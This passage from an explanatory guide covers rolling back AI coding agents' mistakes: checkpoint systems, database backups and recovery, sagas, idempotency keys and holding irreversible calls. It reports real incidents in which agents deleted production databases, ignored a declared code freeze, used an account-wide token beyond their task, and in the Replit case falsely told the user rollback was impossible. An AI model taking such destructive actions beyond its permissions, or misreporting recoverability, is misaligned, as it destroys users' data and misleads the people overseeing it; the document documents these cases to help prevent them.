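These results show how fast DeltaBox is, but the researchers didn't test whether it reduces harm. Its fast restore also covers only the files in the task's folder, so damage elsewhere in the virtual machine would remain.

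### Restoring the conversation

An agent's conversation also needs to match its files. If the user restores the files but not the conversation, the agent may rely on changes that no longer exist.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured how much this matters. Their system saves a checkpoint dₜ each time the agent is about to query the model:

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

Here cₜ is the conversation at step t, and sₜ is the state of the project folder at that step. A stuck agent can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one, dₖ, and write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the folder to sₖ and the conversation to cₖ, then adds the notes from all abandoned attempts. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running those commands again.

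The researchers built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. After a failed attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. It could keep trying until it failed the same one five times in a row. They compared four approaches with two OpenAI models:

| Approach | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |
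| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue from the present state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a safety reviewer | 34.1% | 36.2% |

One task shows why returning an agent to an intermediate point can work best. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, including six that were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote those six with valid files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals. An agent that started again recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library, and failed in all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

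Restoring only some of the parts often worked worse than never going back. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. Without the notes, success was 51.2%, since agents could repeat the same mistakes. When the researchers restored the files but kept the whole conversation, success was 65.9%. A user who rewinds only the conversation in a coding tool should therefore at least tell the agent what has changed in the files.

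AgentRewind's advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that other researchers created. It solved 83.1% of them, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a difference of four tasks. The researchers' own benchmark contains many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, so rewinding has more chances to help there.

The poor results with a safety reviewer don't show that recovery is better than prevention, because the benchmark counted finished tasks and gave the reviewer no credit for preventing harm. The reviewer was also a small model that blocked any action it judged unsafe, and the harness blocked an action if the reviewer gave no readable answer.

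AgentRewind restores only the project folder, and it skips `.env` files, which often contain passwords and settings. If the folder is a git repository, the agent's commits stay in the history after AgentRewind restores the files.

### Restoring long-term memory

Some agents also save notes for later sessions. Suppose the agent in the booking system changes the format of the settings and makes a note of it. If the developer restores the old files but leaves the note in place, the agent may use the wrong format the next day.

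*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's whole memory each time the agent adds to it. The user can ask in plain language to return the memory to an earlier state, for example to how it was before a certain trip. The system compares the request with short descriptions of the saved versions, picks one and restores it.

The researchers tested whether a model could ignore what it had learned after a certain point, without having its memory restored. They asked three small language models questions about long conversations, to be answered as if the later part had never happened, and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The models scored 1 to 3 when they received only an instruction to go back, and 14 to 21 when they also had the whole conversation. After ChronoMem restored the memory, they scored 31 to 39. Larger models may follow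 such an instruction better, but the researchers did not test any.

ChronoMem's weak point was finding the right version to restore. Its first choice was correct in only 20.5% of cases on one benchmark and 33.4% on another, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 39.4%. After a restore, ChronoMem deletes all later versions, so a wrong choice can be harmful. It is safer to check the chosen version first and keep a copy of the current memory.

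The server that runs the language model can also retain traces of abandoned work, because it may cache intermediate calculations from the conversation to save time. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an audit in which leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the conversation. Rebuilding the cache fixed the problem every time. They expect this problem mainly on servers that keep a session open after the user returns to an earlier point, so most users can't fix it themselves. A company that runs its own model server can clear the cache with each restore.

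### A procedure for restoring a snapshot

In the booking system, the developer could restore the files and the agent together as follows:

1. Stop the agent and the test server so that neither changes files during the restore.
2. Take a snapshot of the present state, and copy the agent's logs to a place where neither the agent nor the restore can change them.
3. Restore the damaged files, or the whole file system if nobody else has worked on it since the snapshot.
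4. Restart the test server so that it loads the restored settings.
5. Return the conversation to the same point as the files, or start a new one. Tell the agent what went wrong, and list the refund, the emails and any other outside effects so that it doesn't repeat them.
6. Delete or correct any long-term notes that describe the discarded work.

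## Production databases and cloud resources

Restoring the booking system's source code doesn't undo the agent's changes to customers' records. The production database keeps those records in its own files, usually on a hosting company's machines, so git, checkpoints and snapshots of the developer's computer don't cover them. If the agent moved 300 reservations to the wrong day, they will stay there even after the developer restores every file in the project.

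Reverting only the code can also break a system that was working. Suppose the agent renamed the `date` column in a booking database to `start_date` and updated the code to match. If the developer then reverts the code alone, it queries a column that no longer exists, and every page that shows a booking fails. The developer has to return the code and the database to the same point, or leave both as they are.

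Cloud resources have the same problem. A project may contain a text file that describes the company's servers and disks, but restoring an old version of that file doesn't bring back a deleted disk or its data.

### What each method restores

The simplest way to undo a database change is to make it inside a transaction, which groups commands so that either all of them take effect or none do. A program starts a transaction, makes its changes, and then either saves them with `COMMIT` or discards them with `ROLLBACK`. This lets an agent check its work before committing. If it meant to change four bookings and the database reports 4,000 changed rows, it can roll back before the change reaches any customer. `ROLLBACK` cannot undo changes that have been committed, and most database tools commit each command immediately unless the user has started a transaction. Databases also differ in which commands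 they can roll back. PostgreSQL can roll back the deletion of a table, while MySQL automatically commits the open transaction when a command deletes one.

A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a table or a column. Many migration tools let the developer write a second script that reverses the change. This script restores the structure but not the data. If a migration deletes a column of customers' phone numbers, reversing it creates an empty column with the same name.

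The developer needs a copy to recover lost data. A backup is a separate copy of the database at one moment. A volume snapshot captures the entire virtual disk that holds the database, usually using copy-on-write. Neither includes later changes.

Point-in-time recovery closes most of that gap with a log. Many databases write each change to a log before applying it, so they can recover from a power cut. If the company keeps a full backup and every log file since, it can load the backup into a new database and replay the log up to the moment before the harmful command. The log has to be stored outside the database's own volume, or deleting the volume will delete the log too.

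Some database services can create a branch, a second database that starts with the same contents as the first and shares its unchanged storage. An agent can test a migration on a branch, and the developer can then delete the branch without affecting production. Some services can also create a branch from the database's state at a past moment, which lets the developer recover lost records by copying them from the branch.

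With delayed deletion, the hosting company hides a deleted disk or database but destroys it only after a waiting period. The customer can cancel the deletion during that period.

| Method | What it restores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction rollback | Everything the transaction changed | Works only before the release |
| Reverse migration | The structure of the database | Leaves deleted contents lost |
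| Backup | The database, or sometimes one table, at the time of the copy | Loses later changes |
| Volume snapshot | The whole disk at the time of the snapshot | Loses later changes |
| Backup and log | The database at any moment the log covers | Needs an unbroken log |
| Database branch | Old records, if the service can branch from the past | May disappear if the agent deletes the whole project |
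| Delayed deletion | A deleted disk or database | Doesn't cover rows deleted inside a database that still exists |

A replica, a live second copy that takes over when the first fails, is not on the list because it normally repeats every change, including deletions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a related failure, in which Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the infrastructure of a fund that managed $124 billion. Replication between regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund recovered its data from a backup with another company.

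### Recovery point and recovery time

Two figures describe how well a database can recover. The recovery point is the latest moment to which the company can restore its data, and the company loses any data written after it. The recovery time is how long customers wait for the service to return.

Suppose the booking system takes 60 bookings an hour. The last snapshot is from 14:00, the agent deletes the database at 14:50, and the developer needs 40 minutes to restore it. The company loses the 50 bookings made since 14:00. It also turns away about 40 customers before the service returns at 15:30.

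If the company keeps the log on another system and replays it to 14:49, it loses about one booking instead of 50. It still turns away the other 40 customers, and possibly a few more, because replaying the log takes time. To turn away fewer customers, it needs a second database ready to take over.

The backup schedule determines how much data could be lost in the worst case. In late 2024, *Backups*, a help page from the cloud hosting company Railway, listed daily backups kept for six days, weekly backups kept for 27 days and monthly backups kept for 89 days. With daily backups alone, the booking system could lose up to 24 hours of data, or 1,440 bookings. If nobody noticed the damage for a week, every daily backup would contain it, and the developer would need a weekly or monthly backup from before the damage.

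If the service keeps running after the damage, the developer needs a different kind of restore. Suppose that at 14:50 the agent puts 300 reservations on the wrong day, and by the time somebody notices at 17:50, customers have made another 180 bookings. Returning the whole database to 14:49 would correct the 300 reservations but erase the 180 new bookings. The developer should instead restore the old version as a separate database and copy only the damaged records from it, as with a disk snapshot. WashU I2DB's *Restoring REDCap Data*, a guide for a university's research data, uses this approach. Its procedure retrieves records deleted within the last 30 days from the table's history and writes them to a temporary table, and staff then import them into the live project.

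A restored database also won't match records held elsewhere. If the developer restores it to its state at 14:00, the 50 customers who booked after 14:00 but before the deletion will have paid and received confirmation emails, but the system will have no reservations for them and may sell their places again. If the agent issued its mistaken refund at 14:30, the payment service will have a record of it but the restored database won't, so somebody may issue it again. Before reopening the site, the developer should compare the database with the payment service's records and the sent emails, and re-enter the missing bookings. Some customers may still need a refund or an apology.

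### A false report about rollback

An agent may be wrong about whether the damage it caused can be repaired. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying Replit, an online service whose agent builds and runs applications. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a freeze on changes.

According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by LatestLY, Replit's agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got the data back and the agent had been wrong. Lemkin called the answer a lie. Fortune also offers a simpler explanation, that the agent may not have known about the available recovery options. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still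 existed. The hosting company's control panel and support staff are better sources than the agent on which copies remain.

The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. A separate development database would have prevented the deletion, as long as the agent had no password for the production one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation two days after Lemkin's post about the deletion. NDTV reports that he also promised a mode for planning with the agent without risking code, and pointed to backups that can restore a project with one click.

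### Backups that disappeared with the database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), he describes how Claude Code deleted the platform's database and the snapshots he had counted on.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages. On the evening of 26 February, he asked Claude Code to add a new website to the same setup. Claude had advised keeping them separate, but sharing the setup saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

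The deletion followed from a mix-up over the state file:

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources.
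4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. It also deleted the automated snapshots, because the request to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, was to delete everything. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his control panel and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

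Grigorev writes that support restored everything, but he doesn't say when the snapshot was taken. His automatic backups ran at 2:00, and the deletion happened at about 23:00, so a restore from that day's backup would have missed about 21 hours of submissions.

Anyone who read Terraform's list of planned deletions would have seen the production database on it. Deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, would also have stopped the command. The data was recovered from a copy that Grigorev hadn't known about and couldn't restore himself.

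PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, also lost both its database and its backups. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment on Railway when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

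The agent searched the project's files and found a token, an access key for Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. One call removed the volume and its attached backups.

Railway recovered the startup's recent data. Its statement, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is running again "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Early reports had described the loss as permanent. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old and that Crane was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

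Crane described 30 hours of disruption when he first wrote about the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's first replies indicated it couldn't recover the data. Once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, the company restored the data within 30 minutes, so most of the recovery time was spent reaching somebody who could restore it.

Abdelwahab describes "disaster backups" that Railway stores at another site for every customer, and says the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the control panel. He doesn't state outright which copy Railway used. A customer could not have restored either kind without Railway's help.

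Railway already had two safeguards that could have prevented the loss, but neither applied to the agent's call. Volumes deleted through the control panel could be recovered for 48 hours, but the older API the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API. At the time, Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, and a token limited to the test environment would probably have blocked the call. The token PocketOS had created gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

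Other customers can't count on the same outcome. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same call and posted about it on the company's forum as antjanlaban, in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread ended there.

The new delay also doesn't protect against commands that run inside the database. In May 2026 a customer posting as docrocket-mad asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A database command had deleted all the tables but left the volume intact. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards covered volume deletion, and that Railway could not reverse individual database commands without a backup.

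### Production mistaken for a test database

An agent can also destroy data with a command that sounds harmless. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's July 2026 Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database, hosted on Supabase, and let it execute commands on its own.

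The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, the migration tool, can use a "shadow database" for this, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from the project's migrations. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools. Two tables disappeared because the project's outdated migrations didn't include them.

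The agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that the data was gone and that the agent itself was at fault. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site. This account comes from a single anonymous post, so the details are uncertain, though the mechanism matches how Prisma uses a shadow database.

A filter that searched commands for words such as "drop" or "reset" would have missed this one, but a read-only database account would have prevented the loss whatever command the agent used. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, which Prisma published on the day of Antipov's report, blames such losses more on tools than on agents. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked the most destructive commands from agents it detects unless a person explicitly consents. The company acknowledges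 that this isn't enough and promotes its next version as a safer design.

### Preparing a production database

The four cases suggest the following preparation for the booking system, before an agent starts work:

1. **Separate production access.** Give the agent a development database and keep production passwords and tokens off its machine, including in files unrelated to the task. If it has to examine production data, give it an account that can only read. In an interview with Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that such boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.
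2. **Turn on deletion protection.** Grigorev now uses it in both Terraform and AWS. An agent with full administrator rights could switch it off first, so the agent's account should lack that right.
3. **Keep backups that the agent's credentials can't delete.** Store them under a different account and outside the Terraform setup that manages the database. A copy with a second company also protects against a mistake by the first.
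4. **Save the log elsewhere if a day's loss is too much.** Not every host offers this. In spring 2026 a reply to nouvic, in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, stated that Railway had no log-based point-in-time recovery.
5. **Have a person run changes to production.** The agent can prepare the list of changes. Grigorev now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.
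6. **Rehearse the restore.** Load a backup into a new database, time how long this takes and check the contents.

Grigorev has automated the last step. Every night at about 3:00, a program creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a query that counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database but keeps it until the next night's copy is ready. This tests the backup and leaves him with a spare database he can start in an emergency. The test should compare the count with an expected minimum, because the query also succeeds on an empty table and returns zero.

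Backups can be empty. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes how a Railway customer posting as mycal2 found a production database empty in mid-2026 and tried to restore one of the daily backups. Each attempt created a volume that never connected to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes. Railway found a fault in its restore process and assured the customer that the backups were intact. Five days later it reported that something had deleted the data before the oldest backup, so every backup was empty. Its engineers rebuilt the core records of nine dental practices from traces on the disk, but couldn't recover some of the larger fields. A restore rehearsal and a row count would have exposed the faulty process and the empty backups.

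If an agent deletes a production database despite these precautions, the developer should stop the agent, cut off its access and contact the hosting company at once. Any hidden copy may expire, and new data can overwrite what remains on the disk. The developer should restore the data to a new database, so that a failed attempt doesn't destroy whatever the old one still contains. Once the contents are correct and match the payment records, the developer can connect the booking system to the new database.

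### Undoing failed repairs automatically

Some companies want agents to repair production systems without waiting for a person, which rules out most of these gates. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such repairs and undoes each failed one before trying another.

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. One detects a failure, a second looks for the cause, a third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes them. The first two can only read. The system scores the severity of a state s as

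μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service guarantees (such as a limit on response times), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Each repair proceeds as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
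2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the system is running and the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Suppose the severity starts at 15. A successful upgrade might raise it to 22 while part of the service is off and then lower it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. An upgrade with a faulty program might raise it to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes it and the severity returns to 15. Since every plan either ends no worse than it began or is undone, the severity after any number of plans can't exceed 15. Chen and colleagues prove this assuming that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo is exact.

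The guarantee doesn't cover the time a plan is running. Chen and colleagues call the values 24 and 30 "hidden" because the other agents never act on them, but customers who use the service in those minutes would still experience the failure.

STRATUS's undo relies on Kubernetes, a widely used program that runs containers on many machines. An administrator gives Kubernetes a description of the desired state, such as three running copies of the payment service, and Kubernetes starts or stops containers until the system matches it. Before each change, STRATUS saves the existing description on a stack. To undo a plan, it restores the saved descriptions, newest first. This procedure is fixed and requires no judgement from a language model.

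STRATUS also uses prevention, because some commands can't be undone. It refuses those commands or replaces them with recoverable versions. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures. To find out how much the undo contributed, they also ran two reduced versions:

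| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Further attempts, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 |
| Further attempts, each after an undo | 9 of 13 |

Retrying without an undo barely helped, because a failed repair often left the system harder to fix. The best of the other agents tested solved six of the 13 problems. STRATUS was slower, at 812 seconds per problem against 223, mainly because it made more attempts.

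On ITBench, a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is weaker evidence, since in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed components. That worked only because the simulated faults didn't return after a restart, whereas a wrong setting or a broken disk in a real system would still be there. Both benchmarks are also small, and the researchers used models from 2024, so the results don't show how much the undo would help a current model.

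STRATUS would have protected the databases in the four cases only if it had refused the deletions in advance. Restoring a Kubernetes description can restart a database program, but it can't bring back deleted rows. The severity score might not reveal the loss, because an empty database can run without alerts on healthy machines. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for an application's data and its interactions with outside services, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. Kang and colleagues point out that a person can't review the undo beforehand, because STRATUS records the steps only as the agent acts.

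## Sent messages and calls to outside services

In the booking system, the agent also issued a refund and emailed 40 customers. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo either action, because the results are stored on computers the company doesn't control. The emails are in the customers' mailboxes, and the payment service and the refunded customer's bank have their own records of the refund.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to the "output commit problem" in older research on crash recovery. A computer can return to an earlier state, but it cannot take back what it has already sent to the outside world. The developer can either offset a call's effect with a further action or hold the call until the agent's work has passed a check.

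### Compensation and sagas

Database researchers worked on the first option long before agents existed. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with transactions that run for a long time and delay shorter ones by holding records the shorter ones need. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

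Splitting the work rules out a simple rollback. Other users can act on the result of each short transaction as soon as it finishes, so the database can't just discard it. Each transaction Tᵢ therefore needs a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the saga fails after step j, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* explains that the compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose a booking system creates a customer account, reserves a place and charges the customer's card. If a later step fails, the system has to refund the card before it deletes the account, or it may no longer have the payment details it needs.

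Developers now use sagas for work that spans several services, where no single database can roll everything back. Each service carries out its own step and provides a way to compensate for it.

### What compensation leaves behind

A compensating action can balance the accounts and still leave the customer worse off. For example, the agent might refund a customer who never cancelled, and the company then asks her to pay again. Or the agent might cancel a booking by mistake, and the company then reinstates it.

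| What remains | After the customer repays a mistaken refund | After the company reinstates a cancelled booking |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The payment service may charge for the extra payment | A hotel or airline may keep a cancellation fee |
| Notices | The customer has messages about a refund and a new charge | The customer has a cancellation notice and a second confirmation |
| Knowledge | The customer knows that the company mishandled her money | Anyone who read the notice knows about her trip |
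| Reliance | She may have spent the money | She may have booked elsewhere |

Reliance is often the most expensive of these, and it grows with time. If the company corrects the cancellation within ten minutes, the customer probably won't have acted on it. By the next day, she may have paid for another hotel, and the company may have sold her place to someone else.

Compensation also depends on other people. The company can issue a refund by itself, but it may need the customer's agreement to charge her again. If she refuses, or her card has expired, the company may never recover the money.

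### When somebody has already read the message

Once somebody has read a message, an explanation can still limit the confusion. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that an administrator could return to an earlier time without losing the mail that had arrived since. The server kept regular snapshots and a log of events, such as the arrival of a message or a user's request to delete one. After a mistake, the administrator went through three steps:

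1. **Rewind.** Restore the whole server from a snapshot taken before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** Fix the cause, such as a badly configured spam filter.
3. **Replay.** Run the logged events again on the repaired server, so that it handles the mail from the intervening hours correctly.

Replay could change things that users had already seen. For example, a repaired filter might remove a message that somebody had read an hour earlier. The server therefore compared the replay's results with a record of what it had originally shown each user. If a message was missing or different, the server put an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. It left other differences alone because they were usually the improvement the administrator wanted.

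A user might also have acted on the old version of a message, for instance by deleting it after reading it. If the replay changed that message, the server could cancel the deletion, tell the user in a note and let them decide. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept such notes because mail filters already replaced suspicious messages with similar notes.

Their server could do this because it controlled the mailboxes. The company with the booking system can't change its customers' mailboxes, so it should send a second email that admits the mistake and gives the correct information. It should send this to all 40 customers, because it can't reliably tell who has read the first one.

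### "Undo send" is a delay

Many mail programs wait a short time before sending a message, and the "undo send" button cancels the message during that wait. It doesn't recall a message that has already been sent. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats email as impossible to unsend after some time has passed.

Brown and Patterson used a much longer delay for bounces, the notices that tell a sender that a server has rejected a message. If an administrator's mistake made the server reject good mail, a sender who received a bounce might give up or contact the person some other way. The server therefore immediately sent a preliminary notice that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, and held the final bounce, typically for four hours. If the administrator corrected the mistake in that time, the replay delivered the message and the sender never received a final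 bounce. If the final bounce had already gone out, the replay did not deliver the message, because nobody could know how the sender had responded.

A fixed delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A person who has just pressed "send" may spot a wrong name within seconds, but an agent can send 40 emails while the developer is at lunch, and a ten-second delay would make no difference. The delay has to last until somebody or something has checked the work.

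### The same payment made twice

Restoring an agent after it has called an outside service can lead it to make the call again. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that a user has asked to send $500 to Bob:

1. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the payment request to the bank, which transfers the money.
2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
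3. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment.
4. The agent has no record of the payment in its conversation, so it pays Bob again, with a new reference number.
5. The bank has no payment with that number and treats the request as new. Bob now has $1,000.

Payment services normally prevent double payments with idempotency keys. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The caller attaches a unique key to each request and reuses that key if it has to retry, for example because the connection failed before the reply arrived. The service stores the keys it has handled. When it receives one again, it returns the earlier result without making another payment.

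This works only if the second request carries the same key as the first. A conventional program can save the key before it sends the request and read it back after a crash. In the example, the language model wrote the key, and the restore removed it along with the later part of the conversation. The model then wrote a different one. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't guarantee the same key, because small rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change the text.

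Zheng and colleagues tested the problem using a simulated bank and Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test covered only one model and one kind of payment, but the failure requires nothing unusual except a restore at the wrong moment. Someone in Bob's position could cause repeated crashes to collect more payments, each of which would look legitimate in the bank's records.

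A developer can avoid this failure by having the harness create the key and store it where a restore can't reach it. In the booking system, the harness could build the key from the booking number and the word "refund". A second refund for the same booking would then carry the same key, whatever the agent wrote. The developer would need another rule for bookings that require two partial refunds.

A restore can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In another of the researchers' examples, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In the tests, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected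 every reuse.

### Reports from 12 agent frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also looked for reports of similar problems in 12 frameworks and tools for building or running agents. They found some in every one:

| Framework | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when an agent resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | The agent processes a replayed incoming message twice |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
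| CrewAI | 5 | A group of agents runs twice and resends emails |
| Cursor | 4 | Undoing one agent's work also reverts another's |
| Google ADK | 4 | A rewind leaves outside services as they were |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| n8n | 3 | A retry charges a customer again |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | The agent repeats function calls |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when the agent starts a reply early |
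| OpenHands | 1 | The agent repeats git commits |
| Vercel AI | 1 | The agent repeats tool calls |

None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem in LangGraph and said it was hard to fix within the framework's design. Google's documentation warns that rewinding a session cannot undo effects on outside services.

In several of these reports, an ordinary fault made a step run twice without any restore. The survey therefore shows that duplicated calls are a common complaint, but not how many of them result from restores. As with the 290 reports of misused files, the counts can't be used to rank the tools.

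As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as a reference number or the time, and compare those that express what the user wants, such as the amount and the recipient. The next step would depend on the result:

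- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old reply and doesn't make the call again.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier call. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before the attempt.

ACRFence hasn't been built, so nobody knows how often its comparison would be wrong. For example, two customers named Smith might each be owed an $80 refund. If the model classified the second refund as a repeat of the first, the agent would receive the first customer's receipt and the second customer would get no refund.

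### Holding an email until the booking succeeds

The agent can't repeat or regret a call that hasn't left yet. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that lets an agent carry out the steps it can later cancel and holds the ones it can't. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that tells Atomix what the tool changes and which of these classes its effects belong to:

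- **Reversible effects**, such as a refundable reservation, take place at once. The adapter says how to cancel them. Some cancellations carry a fee.
- **Bufferable effects**, such as writing a local file, wait in a temporary area, much like staged files.
- **Irreversible effects**, such as an email or a bank transfer, wait until the whole task succeeds.

Mohammadi and colleagues base this division on earlier work on database transactions, for which they cite Jim Gray's 1978 notes on database operating systems.

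Their main example is an agent that books a holiday. The agent has to reserve a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then send the customer a confirmation. Atomix handles the task as follows:

1. It opens a transaction for the whole booking.
2. The agent reserves the flight, the hotel and the car. These calls run at once, and the agent receives the real confirmations.
3. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix holds the message and tells the agent that it is in the queue.
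4. When the agent has no more calls in progress, the program that runs it closes the transaction, and Atomix rejects any later additions.
5. Atomix checks that no earlier, unfinished work affects the same reservations and that none of them has changed since the agent read it. A developer can add further checks here.
6. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If a step has failed, it cancels the completed reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

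The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and its staff will have seen the reservation made and then cancelled. But the customer never receives a confirmation for a holiday that isn't happening.

The first check in step 5 matters when several agents work on the same bookings. Atomix numbers pieces of work in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource, such as one reservation. The counter reaches a given number only when all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. Let R(T) be the resources that task T has read or changed, and let e(T) be the highest number among its steps. Atomix may release the task's effects only if

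frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose task 7 is cancelling a hotel reservation when task 8 prepares an email about the same hotel. Atomix makes task 8 wait until task 7 finishes. If task 7 cancelled the reservation, the email was based on old information, so Atomix discards it and restarts task 8. When Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents change the same orders, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes in 100 runs. A simpler method, which locked an order only during each call, allowed about five per run.

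### How well holding worked

To test how well each method held back emails, the researchers gave it 500 emails that it should not send. Each task went wrong in one of five ways: a tool failed, the agent chose a different plan, the data changed, a final check rejected the task, or the task ran out of time. Any emails sent went to a test server that kept everything it received.

| Method | Wrong emails sent |
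|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Compensation alone | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Atomix, with the email misclassified | 300 of 500 (60%) |
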